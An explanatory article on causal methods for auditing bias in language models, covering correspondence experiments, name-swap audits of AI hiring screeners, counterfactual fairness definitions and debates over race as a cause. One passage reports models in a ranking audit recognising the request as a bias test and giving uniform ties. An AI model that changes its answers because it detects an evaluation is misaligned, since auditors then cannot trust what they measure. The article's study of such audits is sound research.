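# Measuring the causal effect of a sensitive attribute on language model outputs

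## Causal effects, matched experiments and language models

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. Employers use them to sort job applications, clinicians use them to assess patients, and many people ask them for advice. Researchers therefore want to know whether a model's output depends on a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as gender or race, for which the law restricts unequal treatment or most people consider it wrong. They usually change a sign of the attribute in the input, keep the rest the same, and measure how the output changes.

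Suppose a researcher takes a résumé for a warehouse supervisor job, puts the name Daniel Harris at the top and asks a model to rate the applicant from 1 to 5. The model returns a 4. The researcher changes Daniel to Rachel, sends the file again in a new request and gets a 3. The name is the cue, the text that signals the attribute, here gender, to the model. The two files form a counterfactual pair, which is a pair of inputs meant to differ only in the cue. Whether the change of name lowered the rating depends on how one defines an effect, and on how often the model would give a 4 and then a 3 to the same file under the same name.

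### Potential outcomes and confounding

Statisticians define a causal effect as a difference between two outcomes for the same case. Jerzy Neyman proposed the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended it to causal questions in general. A given résumé has two potential outcomes, Y(1), the rating it would get under a man's name, and Y(0), the rating it would get under a woman's name. The individual effect is Y(1) - Y(0), which for the Harris résumé is 4 - 3 = 1. The average effect is E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over some stated set of résumés. Researchers should state in advance which of these effects is their estimand, the exact quantity they set out to estimate, because the two can differ. If a man's name raises the ratings of half the résumés by one point and lowers the ratings of the other half by one point, the average effect is zero even though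 the name changes every résumé's rating.

With people, one of the two outcomes is always missing, because nobody can both take an aspirin and not take it at the same moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Comparing different people does not solve it. The warehouse might find applicants at a veterans' job fair, which brings mostly men with long work records, and at a college fair, which brings more women with short ones. The men would then get better ratings than the women even if the name had no influence, because the fair affects both the name on the file and the experience in it. A variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome is a confounder, and the distortion it produces is confounding.

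Judea Pearl's do-notation keeps the two comparisons apart. E[Y | A = 1] is the mean rating among files that happened to arrive with a man's name, veterans' fair and all. E[Y | do(A = 1)] is the mean rating if somebody put a man's name on every file. The "do" marks an intervention, a deliberate change to one variable made in order to see what follows. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, write the total effect of an attribute A on an outcome Y in this way:

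P(Y = y | do(A = a1)) - P(Y = y | do(A = a0))

If A is only the name on the file and Y is a yes-or-no decision, this is the same quantity as E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]. If A is the applicant's gender, it includes all of gender's effects on the applicant's career before the résumé existed, and changing the name does not alter any of those effects.

Randomising the cue removes the confounding. If a coin toss decides which name goes on each file, the name is unrelated to the job fair, the work record or anything else in the file. The files with men's names and the files with women's names are then alike on average in everything but the name, so the difference between their mean ratings estimates the average effect, though not the effect for any single file.

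### The correspondence experiment

Economists faced this problem when studying employers, long before researchers faced it with language models. Employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, so a racial gap between workers who look alike in a survey may come from something the researcher never saw. One remedy was to train pairs of actors, matched on height, dress and manner, and send them to real interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) list the weaknesses of this method in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal*. Training cannot make two people identical, and the actors know the purpose of the study and may change their behavior to fit it. They also cost so much that studies use few pairs, so one badly matched pair can drive the result.

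The alternative is the correspondence experiment, in which researchers send matched applications that differ only in signals of group membership and compare the responses. British researchers were doing this by 1970, although some early studies did not fully match the applicants' skills. Bertrand and Mullainathan introduced random assignment of names on a large scale. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, usually four per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. Within each quality level, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people in Chicago did not readily link to the expected race.

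Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a White name helped an applicant as much as about eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés also helped applicants with Black names less, raising their callback rate from 6.19% to 6.70%, compared with 8.50% to 10.79% for applicants with White names.

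These are average effects. No employer received the same résumé under two names, for the obvious reason that somebody would have noticed. Bertrand and Mullainathan did count advertisements, and found that 8.4% of employers favoured the White applicants and 3.5% the Black ones, while most of the rest called nobody. But an employer who called only the White applicant may simply have liked that résumé better. The randomisation deals with this across 1,300 employers and cannot deal with it for one. (The experiment also measures responses to names, which are an imperfect stand-in for race.)

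Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise on a scale large enough to study individual companies. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), they sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large firms. They planned to send each job eight applications in four pairs, each with one Black and one White name, leaving a day or two between pairs so that employers would not detect the experiment. Within 30 days, the firms contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for the other details of the applications, the gap was 2.1 percentage points.

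Their result for gender shows that an average effect of zero does not rule out effects at individual firms. Overall, firms contacted men and women at about the same rate, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms, with some favouring men and others favouring women. Kline and colleagues could detect this variation only because they had aimed to send each company about a thousand applications.

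### What a model returns

Replacing the recruiter with a language model changes what counts as an outcome. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. If the prompt asks whether to interview Daniel Harris, the model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no". The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It repeats the process until the reply is complete.

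A model can give different answers to the same résumé. If it says yes with probability 0.6, two identical requests get different answers with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so a researcher who sends each version of a résumé once and gets one yes and one no has learned very little. It makes more sense to treat the probability of a yes as the potential outcome. If the model says yes with probability 0.6 when the name is Daniel and 0.5 when it is Rachel, the individual effect is 0.1.

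Some providers disclose these probabilities. When they do not, the researcher must estimate them from repeated requests. With n requests for each version, the standard error of the estimated effect is the square root of (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/n. With 100 requests per version, this is 0.07, which is too large to distinguish an effect of 0.1 from no effect. With 2,500, it is 0.014.

Many researchers avoid repeated sampling by setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. This can distort the measured effect. If the probability of a yes is 0.55 for one prompt and 0.45 for its match, the answers become a certain yes and a certain no, so a small effect looks total. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, both answers become yes and a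 large effect disappears. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in models' answers, cites Miller's more general warning that temperature zero can bias an estimate. In one true-or-false test, moving from temperature 1 to 0 shifted the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance.

Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies, a result *GYROval* also reports. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) trace the variation to rounding. A chip rounds its sums, so the total depends slightly on the order of the terms, which can change with whatever else the chip is processing. In the four models they tested, token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.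 At temperature zero, this matters mostly when the most likely tokens are nearly tied, as the language benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) also notes. Changing a name is also most likely to change the answer in these cases. The problem is worse on long tasks, where *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each software agent ten times on the same tasks and found that success rates varied at least as much at temperature zero as at a higher setting.

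### Asking about both versions

Despite this inconvenience, testing a model has a large advantage over testing people. A recruiter who has read Daniel Harris's résumé on Monday will recognise Rachel Harris's on Tuesday, but a model that receives each version in a separate request, with no stored history, has no trace of the other. The researcher can therefore "observe both potential outcomes", as *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) says of simulated data, apart from sampling noise. With people, one outcome is always missing. The method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) needs only two queries for each decision it checks. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argued before the present models existed that, given suitable legal requirements, algorithms would make discrimination easier to detect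 than it is in human decisions.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used the design of Kline and colleagues and had models answer yes or no to the same profile under different names. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023 and the oldest they tested, answered yes only to the man in 1,750 of 48,048 pairs and only to the woman in 827. The average effect is (1,750 - 827)/48,048, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. The decisions differed in 2,577 pairs (5.4%), and the woman did better in about a third of those. Neither field experiment could have produced these counts. However, Gao and colleagues treated temperature zero as deterministic, and some of the 2,577 differences may be near-ties decided by rounding. Such noise should add about equally to both counts, so it inflates the 5.4% much more than it changes the 1.92.

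The matched versions have to be sent in separate requests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rank sets of four applications that were identical except for names signalling different races. The models ranked all four equally in every set. They also gave equal ranks in every set where the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and when asked what such a request was for, they usually described a test of fairness or bias. The instructions allowed ties, so equal ranks for otherwise identical applications are partly just the correct answer, but a comparison that always produces a tie cannot measure an effect.

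### A gap without an effect

The effect of the name and the gap between groups are different quantities, as a small example can show. In this example, four people apply, and a screener scores them on experience alone, giving each person 40 points plus 5 for each year.

| Applicant | Years of experience | Score | Score with a name of the other gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 9 | 85 | 85 |
| Mark | 7 | 75 | 75 |
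| Rachel | 7 | 75 | 75 |
| Anna | 5 | 65 | 65 |

The men average 80 and the women 70, so E[Y | A = 1] - E[Y | A = 0] = 10, which is the men's two extra years times 5 points. Swapping the names changes no score, so every individual effect is zero. The average effect, E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)], is therefore also zero, which is consistent with the 10-point difference between the groups.

American discrimination law has a separate concept for each. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. An employer whose decision to contact an applicant depends on the applicant's perceived race has engaged in it, whatever the motive. Disparate impact means that a rule which is neutral on its face puts one protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. In employment such a rule is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is related to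 the job and consistent with business necessity. (In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability, but the statutes and the case law stand.)

The name swap tests for disparate treatment. It resembles the "but-for" question that Binkyte and colleagues find at the centre of discrimination law, which is whether this person would have got a different result but for the characteristic. Computer scientists have based a criterion called counterfactual fairness on a similar question. The screener in the table passes the swap, but it could still have an unlawful disparate impact, depending on the ten-point gap and on whether two more years of experience make someone a better warehouse supervisor.

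Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, measured both quantities in the same pool of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. GPT-3.5 gave its top rating to women more often than to men, but the rates were nearly equal at a lower cut-off. The researchers could not tell from these figures whether the results came from the model or from differences between the applicants. They then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and the models they tested rated the women's versions moderately higher on average. When they removed names and pronouns, the gaps between the groups of real applicants hardly changed, and the models could still accurately infer an applicant's race and gender from the remaining text.

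## Causal definitions of bias and where they disagree

Causal definitions of bias differ mainly over whether changing a sensitive attribute should also change the things it influences. For example, an applicant's gender may have affected the length of their work record, which stays the same when only the name is deleted from the application. The definitions also differ over whether to compare averages or individuals. A screener can therefore be fair under one definition and biased under another, even when everyone agrees about how it works.

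### Equal averages under intervention

Let A be the applicant's gender, 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and let Ŷ be the screener's decision, 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. The weakest causal definition, interventional parity, requires the interview rate to be the same if everybody were a man as if everybody were a woman:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0))

This permits any amount of unequal treatment, provided it cancels out. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives an example in which a background trait U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome equals A when U = 1 and 1 - A when U = 0. Suppose U = 1 means the applicant wants the day shift and U = 0 the night shift. The screener then interviews men who want days and women who want nights. Half of the applicants would get an interview if all were men, and half if all were women, so the averages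 are equal, yet changing any single applicant's gender reverses the decision for that applicant.

Interventional parity is close to demographic parity, an older criterion that makes no causal claim. Demographic parity requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0), or equal rates among the men and women who actually apply. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) shows that the two criteria coincide when nothing else in the causal model influences the attribute. The shift-based screener satisfies both, but a name swap would expose a language model that behaved this way, because the two versions of every file would get opposite answers.

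### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, wanted a guarantee for each person, which equal averages cannot give. Their definition needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and of background factors, U, that nobody observes. (They take it that gender can be a cause, which some scholars dispute.) With X for a person's observed features, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, for all values x and a, every output y and every other possible value a′ of the attribute,

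P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the probability of output y for a person with features x and attribute a, and the right side is that probability for the same person had the attribute been a′. Both sides condition on the same facts, which determine what can be inferred about U, the part of the person that stays the same in both worlds.

A small example shows how to compute the right side. Suppose that years of experience follow E = 3 + A + U, so that being a man adds one year, and that a screener gives the score Y = 2E - 2A. Rachel has five years of experience and scores 10. The calculation of what she would have scored as a man has three steps:

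1. Abduction: infer the background factors from the facts. Since 5 = 3 + 0 + U, Rachel's U is 2.
2. Action: replace the value of the attribute, setting A = 1.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same U. Experience becomes 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, and the score is 2 × 6 - 2 = 10.

The score does not change for anyone, because substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 2(3 + A + U) - 2A = 6 + 2U, which does not contain A. The screener is counterfactually fair even though it uses gender explicitly and subtracts two points from every man's score.

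Ordinary regression can produce such a rule. If job performance equals 2U, a regression of performance on experience and gender gives exactly the weights 2 and -2. Kusner and colleagues prove the general linear case, using car insurance as an example. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than others. An insurer that prices by colour alone therefore overcharges members of that race, while one that uses both colour and race can infer aggression and charge only for that. The result fails if the attribute also affects the outcome itself, for instance because customers or employers later discriminate.

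Kusner and colleagues also tried their definition on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance test. They assumed that race and sex influence all of these, so one of their fair predictors used only the part of the earlier results that race and sex did not explain. Its typical error was 0.918, against 0.873 for a predictor that used everything and 0.894 for one that omitted race and sex. When they simulated students with a different race, the predictions from the one that omitted race and sex still changed. This check assumed that one of their own causal models was true, so it shows how the criterion works but provides little evidence about real law students.

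The definition compares probabilities, so a language model that outputs "yes" with the same probability for both versions of a file satisfies it, even when two sampled answers differ. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* uses the term "strong counterfactual fairness" for the stricter requirement that the prediction itself be identical whatever the attribute.

### Holding experience fixed or letting it change

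A name swap changes A but not E. Under a man's name, Rachel's file still shows five years of experience, so its score falls to 2 × 5 - 2 = 8. The screener therefore treats everybody alike when experience responds to gender, but takes two points off any file when a woman's name is changed to a man's.

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) call the two kinds of change ceteris paribus ("all else equal") and mutatis mutandis ("changing what needs to be changed"). In a ceteris paribus change, only the attribute changes. They put Bertrand and Mullainathan's correspondence experiment in this class. In a mutatis mutandis change, whatever the attribute would have influenced changes too, as in counterfactual fairness. The table applies both kinds of change to Rachel.

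| Screener | Rachel's score | Ceteris paribus: a man with 5 years | Mutatis mutandis: a man with 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 2E | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Y = 2E - 2A | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Each screener passes one test and fails the other. More generally, if a screener's score is bE + cA, the swap moves the score by c (the direct effect) and the full change moves it by b + c. Both are zero only if b is zero, so as long as gender affects experience, no screener of this form that gives any weight to experience can satisfy both definitions.

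The two definitions lead to different readings of results such as those of Gaebler and colleagues, who found that models rated the women's versions of teaching applications moderately higher. Ceteris paribus, this is a bias in favour of women. Mutatis mutandis, the higher ratings might compensate the right amount, too much or too little for experience that women lost because of their gender. Swapping the gender on an application cannot show which is true, because it gives no information about how the applicants' careers would have gone had their gender been different. A rejected man could complain simply that a woman with an identical file got a better rating, which would be disparate treatment under American law.

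Alvarez and Ruggieri prefer the mutatis mutandis change wherever the attribute is a social construct that shapes people's opportunities. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Their causal model gives her male counterpart a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare the rejection rate among women similar to her with the rate among men similar to this counterpart. On synthetic and real data, the method found more cases of possible discrimination than it did with salary held fixed. This is expected, because a bank that rewards high salaries will accept more men who earn 50,796 than men who earn 35,000. The number of cases therefore depends heavily on the causal model, and Alvarez and Ruggieri describe theirs as an agreed view of the problem, which need not be the only or the correct one.

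### Swapping words in a text

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, brought the idea to programs that read text. They studied classifiers that estimate the probability that an online comment is toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. One such classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Under their definition, a classifier f is counterfactually fair if

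|f(x) - f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the set of altered versions of x and ε is the largest difference one is willing to tolerate. In the version they measured, which they call counterfactual token fairness, Φ only exchanges words that name groups, such as "gay" and "straight". The 96-point gap fails under any sensible ε.

Although the definition shares its name with Kusner and colleagues' criterion, it is a ceteris paribus test, with no equation for how the rest of the comment would have differed if the commenter had been writing about another group. Garg and colleagues point out that this makes the intervention well defined, because anyone can alter a word, whereas nobody can straightforwardly alter a person's race. The definition also applies to each pair separately, so differences in opposite directions can't cancel out, as they can when only the averages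 have to be equal.

A classifier can pass this test even if it responds to other words associated with a group. For example, replacing every group name with the same placeholder guarantees a difference of zero, but the classifier may still respond to those other words. Single-word swaps can also produce strange sentences. Turning "Christians go to church" into a natural sentence about Jews also requires changing "church" to "synagogue", which is a mutatis mutandis change because it adjusts other details to fit the new group.

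Some pairs should get different answers. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that scored them equally would be wrong, probably at the expense of gay people. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and exclude them from the requirement. They expected fewer of these pairs among harmless comments, so as a rule of thumb they measured fairness separately on comments that human raters had marked as non-toxic. In general, someone has to decide which pairs deserve equal answers before the definition can be applied.

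### Free-text answers

A chatbot's reply to a request for advice has no single score to compare. Two replies can use different words and give the same advice, or use similar words and assume different things about the reader. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, try to define bias for this case. They build two prompts, x and x′, that share all their content except the demographic expression. The model is counterfactually invariant if, for every behaviour h,

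p_θ(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p_θ(H(Y) = h | x′)

Here Y is the reply, p_θ is the probability under the model, and H(Y) extracts what matters in the reply: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Names and pronouns may differ. This is also a ceteris paribus definition, since only the demographic expression in the prompt changes. It compares distributions, so two sampled replies need not match.

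Nobody has a general procedure for computing H, so Demir and colleagues replace it with a reward model, a program trained on human preferences to score the quality of each reply. If the reward model responded only to the behaviour that H describes, equal behaviour would produce equal rewards. Equal rewards would still not imply equal behaviour, because a reply that steers a woman towards teaching and one that steers a man towards engineering could both be well written and earn the same reward. The training objective also matches only the average rewards, so differences can cancel out within a pair, much as they do under interventional parity.

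Reward models also lack a common scale across prompts. Their training only compares replies to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every reward under one prompt would change nothing in training. Demir and colleagues gave a reward model identical replies under both prompts of a pair. It scored them 0.243 higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black one, and 0.236 higher for a man than for a woman. Their best method therefore switches words such as "she" and "he" in one reply, then scores both replies under the same prompt, which cancels any constant offset due to the prompt.

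Demir and colleagues also had to decide when a model's response should stay the same across groups. Of their 2,582 pairs of prompts, they labelled 1,737 as invariant (cooking instructions for a Black or a white user), 379 as dependent (a request for notable female or male filmmakers) and 466 as agnostic, meaning that the response may vary or stay the same (advice before a blind date). They acknowledge that these labels depend on value judgments that people could dispute.

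Training a small model only to maximise the reward made its replies more helpful but less invariant. Methods meant to preserve invariance slowed this loss but did not prevent it. One method, which trained the model to predict the same next word under both prompts, did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but much worse on free text, where the replies began alike and then diverged. So a model can come close to meeting Garg and colleagues' definition on short answers and still fail on longer ones. The free-text scores came from three other language models, each of which saw one reply at a time and had to estimate how its assessment would change if the person belonged to the other group. This measures the difference between two distributions only indirectly, and a judge model with its own stereotypes could miss some of that difference.

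### From a job to a gender

All of these definitions start from the attribute and look at the effect on the output. Chen, C R and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, reverse the arrow. Their benchmark, OccuGender, puts a job in the prompt and measures which gender the model predicts for the person who holds it. The estimand is P(G | do(S = s)), where S is the job and G the predicted gender. They set out five requirements for such a test:

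- Researchers should choose the stereotypes and the sentence templates independently, so that the wording of a template does not confound the effect of the job.
- The labelling of what counts as a stereotype should be objective, without relying on annotators' opinions.
- The model should have few possible answers to choose from. There are endless ways to express a stereotype but only a few pronouns, which is the reason for predicting gender from the job.
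- The test should cover explicit bias, where the model states the stereotype, and implicit bias, where it takes the stereotype for granted.
- The test should include non-binary genders.

To meet the first requirement, they combined every job with every template and averaged over the templates:

P(G | do(S = s)) ≈ (1/50) × the sum of P(G | S = s, T = t) over the 50 templates t

The jobs were 20 of the most male-dominated and 20 of the most female-dominated in 2021 US employment statistics. Half of the templates are direct questions about the person's gender, and the other half have the model continue a sentence such as "I met a nurse the other day" with a pronoun. The averaging matters because a template's wording also affects the models' predictions. In early trials, wording in which the person actively did something, such as giving advice, made the models more likely to predict a man.

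Chen and colleagues tested ten small open models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the lowest and highest results among them, next to the actual share of workers.

| Prediction | Asked for the gender | Continuing with a pronoun | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, for male-dominated jobs | 73.5% to 100% | 73.0% to 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Female, for female-dominated jobs | 54.1% to 86.9% | 55.3% to 87.2% | 89.2% |
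| Neither, for all jobs | 0% to 13.6% | 3.2% to 16.2% | not given |

"Neither" includes non-binary answers and "they" used for someone whose gender is unknown. Models further trained to follow instructions usually predicted women more often for female-dominated jobs. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 54.4% to 85.3% when the question was explicit.

Chen and colleagues describe these results as substantial bias, but they deliberately don't define what an unbiased model would do, and how the models are judged depends on that definition. Compared with an even split between men and women, all ten models are stereotyped. If the ideal is to assume nothing about gender, nearly all of them fail badly. Compared with the labour statistics, all ten predict women too rarely for female-dominated jobs, and a model that reproduced the statistics exactly would look more stereotyped than most of them.

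The two directions also support different claims. OccuGender can show that a model predicts that a firefighter of unspecified gender is a man, which is relevant to stories, translations and letters of reference, but it cannot show that the model would rate a woman's application to the fire service lower than a man's. A model could predict a man and still rate both applications the same, or predict both genders equally often and rate the applications differently. Showing how a model treats applicants of different genders requires intervening on the applicant's gender or on a cue for it.

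### The untestable part of the causal model

Counterfactual fairness depends on equations such as E = 3 + A + U, which no experiment can fully check. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives an example that can be adapted to Rachel. The equation assumes that she would have the same U as a woman and as a man. Suppose instead that each person has two background terms, U₀ for life as a woman and U₁ for life as a man, drawn from the same bell curve around zero, with correlation ρ between them. Rachel's U₀ is 2, so her expected U₁ is 2ρ and her expected score as a man is 6 + 4ρ. If ρ = 1, this equals her actual score of 10 and the screener is fair, but if ρ = 0, it is only 6. Even a perfect experiment that assigned gender at random would produce the same data for every value of ρ, because each person can be observed as only one gender.

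Kusner and colleagues, including Silva, conceded this from the start. They wrote that counterfactual assumptions are in general "unfalsifiable" even with experimental data on every variable, and that a model passing the available tests is still a conjecture, open to revision. They also argued that using averages instead does not avoid the problem, because anyone who adds that equal averages do not hide gains for some people that offset losses for others is implicitly making a counterfactual claim. This is a fair reply to critics who want to make claims about individuals, but a regulator who cares only about group rates can ignore it.

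Later researchers have tried to report the uncertainty. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) audits a predictor against a set of causal graphs that fit the data and the experts' constraints, whereas earlier audits used a single graph. Silva recommends partial identification, which means reporting the range of answers the data allow, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies it to audits.

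Counterfactual fairness is partly testable. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves for a simple model of university admissions that, if nothing confounds the attribute, a counterfactually fair rule must also satisfy demographic parity. Unequal admission rates would therefore show that either the rule is not counterfactually fair or the attribute is confounded. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) made the stronger claim that the two criteria are practically equivalent. Silva replies that a rule can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. The shift-based screener is an example, since it interviews half of the men and half of the women but reverses its decision for anyone whose gender changes.

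Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, raise a more serious objection to most published models, which assume that the background factors are independent of the attribute. For law school data, this implies that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades would on average have been the same as those of the women who applied. But some of those men might never have applied if they had been born female. Even if the assumption holds in the whole population, it generally fails in the data when people's gender or achievements affect whether they are included.

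The warehouse example illustrates this. Let U be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and suppose only people with at least five years of experience apply. The women who apply have five or six years, 5.5 on average, and the men have five, six or seven, 6 on average. An analyst who assumes independence concludes that being a man adds half a year, when it adds one, and builds the screener 2E - A. Male and female applicants then get the same average score, 11. But Rachel, who scores 10 as a woman, would have scored 2 × 6 - 1 = 11 as a man.

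Fawkes and colleagues show that this failure can sometimes be proved. The Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records from 1994, includes everyone in the source who met certain conditions, such as positive working hours and more than $100 in earnings. If a model with independent background factors gave the right counterfactuals for sex, no woman could have had more than a 0.475 probability of being included, whatever her characteristics. But women who met the conditions were certain to be included, so no such model gives the right counterfactuals. A predictor built on such a model is guaranteed only to satisfy demographic parity in the data at hand.

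Silva accepts that selection is a serious problem but disputes an example from Fawkes and colleagues, in which a law school applicant has earned good grades despite a severe disability. Fawkes and colleagues argue that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this person as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a predictor can use both the actual grades and the higher grades the person would have had without the disability, and will then rank this person at least as high as someone with equal grades and no disability. This reply works if the causal model estimates those higher grades correctly, which selection makes difficult.

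Fawkes and colleagues also consider a more modest counterfactual, in which the applicant's sex differs only from the moment of application. Grades and test results come before that moment, so they should stay unchanged, and the right procedure is to flip only the attribute. With a language model, this means swapping the name, which doesn't require an equation for how the applicant's career would have gone.

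## Whether race and gender can be treated as causes

A researcher can easily swap the name on an application, but cannot change the applicant's gender. Some prominent statisticians have concluded that gender and race have no causal effects at all. Their argument has three steps:

1. A cause must be something that an experimenter could, at least in principle, change.
2. Nobody can change a person's race or gender while the person stays the same.
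3. Therefore race and gender are not causes.

If the argument is sound, "the model rated Rachel lower because she is a woman" cannot describe a causal effect, and definitions of bias that rely on setting a person's gender to another value have no clear meaning. Critics have disputed both premises, while other researchers have looked for something closely related to race or gender that an experiment can change.

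### No causation without manipulation

Holland (1986) gave the best-known version of the premise about manipulation in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, arguing that only things that could be treatments in experiments can be causes. He compares three explanations of a woman's good exam result. "Because her teacher coached her" describes a treatment, since the teacher could have chosen not to coach her and she would then have got some other mark. "Because she studied" is a harder case, since an experimenter cannot verifiably make somebody study. "Because she is a woman" means only that women did better than men on average.

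The best reason to accept the premise is that an effect is a difference between two outcomes, and the second outcome is undefined until someone specifies how the change would come about. Suppose Rachel had been a man. She might have been male from conception, have begun living as a man at twenty, or have put a man's name on her application this morning. Her work record could differ in each case, and so could her rating. Describing an experiment forces the researcher to choose which change they mean. The experiment only has to be conceivable, so Holland does not rule out a cause just because the experiment would be too expensive or unethical.

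Pearl rejects the requirement that people be able to manipulate a cause. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, cite his example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although nobody can move it. In Pearl's framework, X causes Y if Y is a function of X, so that changes in X bring changes in Y. The intervention do(X = x) takes place inside the model, so nobody has to be able to carry it out in the world.

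The moon example is less decisive than it looks. One can imagine moving the moon, which may be all that Holland's "in principle" requires. Physicists also have well-tested equations for how the tides would respond, while nobody has such equations for how Rachel's career would have gone. Pearl's framework therefore permits race and gender as causes, but assigning a value to their effects still requires a credible model.

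In *Is race a cause?*, Marcellesi (2013) finds a better counterexample in Holland's own article. Holland denies that achievement in primary school can be a cause of the choice of secondary school, because it is difficult to imagine achievement as an experimental treatment. But a pupil's results help determine which schools will admit the pupil, so they do affect the choice. Marcellesi concludes that some causes do not fit the framework, and would replace the slogan "no causation without manipulation" with "No causation without counterfactual states". On this view, things must have been able to turn out otherwise, even if no experiment could have changed them.

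### The same person with a different race

Under this weaker requirement, the argument depends on whether the same person could have had a different race or gender. Holland thinks not, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. His view has some merit. Race and gender affect a person's upbringing, friendships, schooling and treatment by strangers, and it is unclear whether someone for whom all of these were different would still be the same person.

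Marcellesi answers with an imaginary experiment. Suppose that race r depends on biological factors b and environmental factors e, so that r = f(b, e). Thirty days after conception, scientists randomly assign both to embryos, changing b by genetic engineering and e by swapping embryos between mothers. The experiment would be deeply unethical and is impossible with current technology, but Holland's rule does not exclude it for either reason. Marcellesi concedes that it fails if race is defined by descent, because the embryo keeps its biological parents. Where it works, it measures the effect of living a whole life as a member of one race rather than another, which is little help to someone investigating a single employer.

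Race can also change during a person's life, at least as people report and record it. Over a 19-year period, Americans who lost their jobs were more likely afterwards to identify as Black and to be seen as Black, and those who married were more likely to identify as white and to be seen as white, regardless of how they were classified before. Some people also change gender. In any ordinary sense they all remain the same people, so race and gender are not as fixed as the argument requires. But these changes rarely happen without other changes that could also affect how a person is treated. If someone's recorded race changes after they lose a job, an employer might reject them because of the job loss rather than their race.

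Denying that race is ever a cause also makes discrimination hard to explain. Marcellesi imagines a society with a single employer, who pays members of group A 30% less than equally qualified members of group B because the employer believes group A's work is worth less. The obvious explanation of a group A worker's low pay is that she belongs to group A and the employer holds this belief about the group, but anyone who denies that race can be a cause needs a different explanation.

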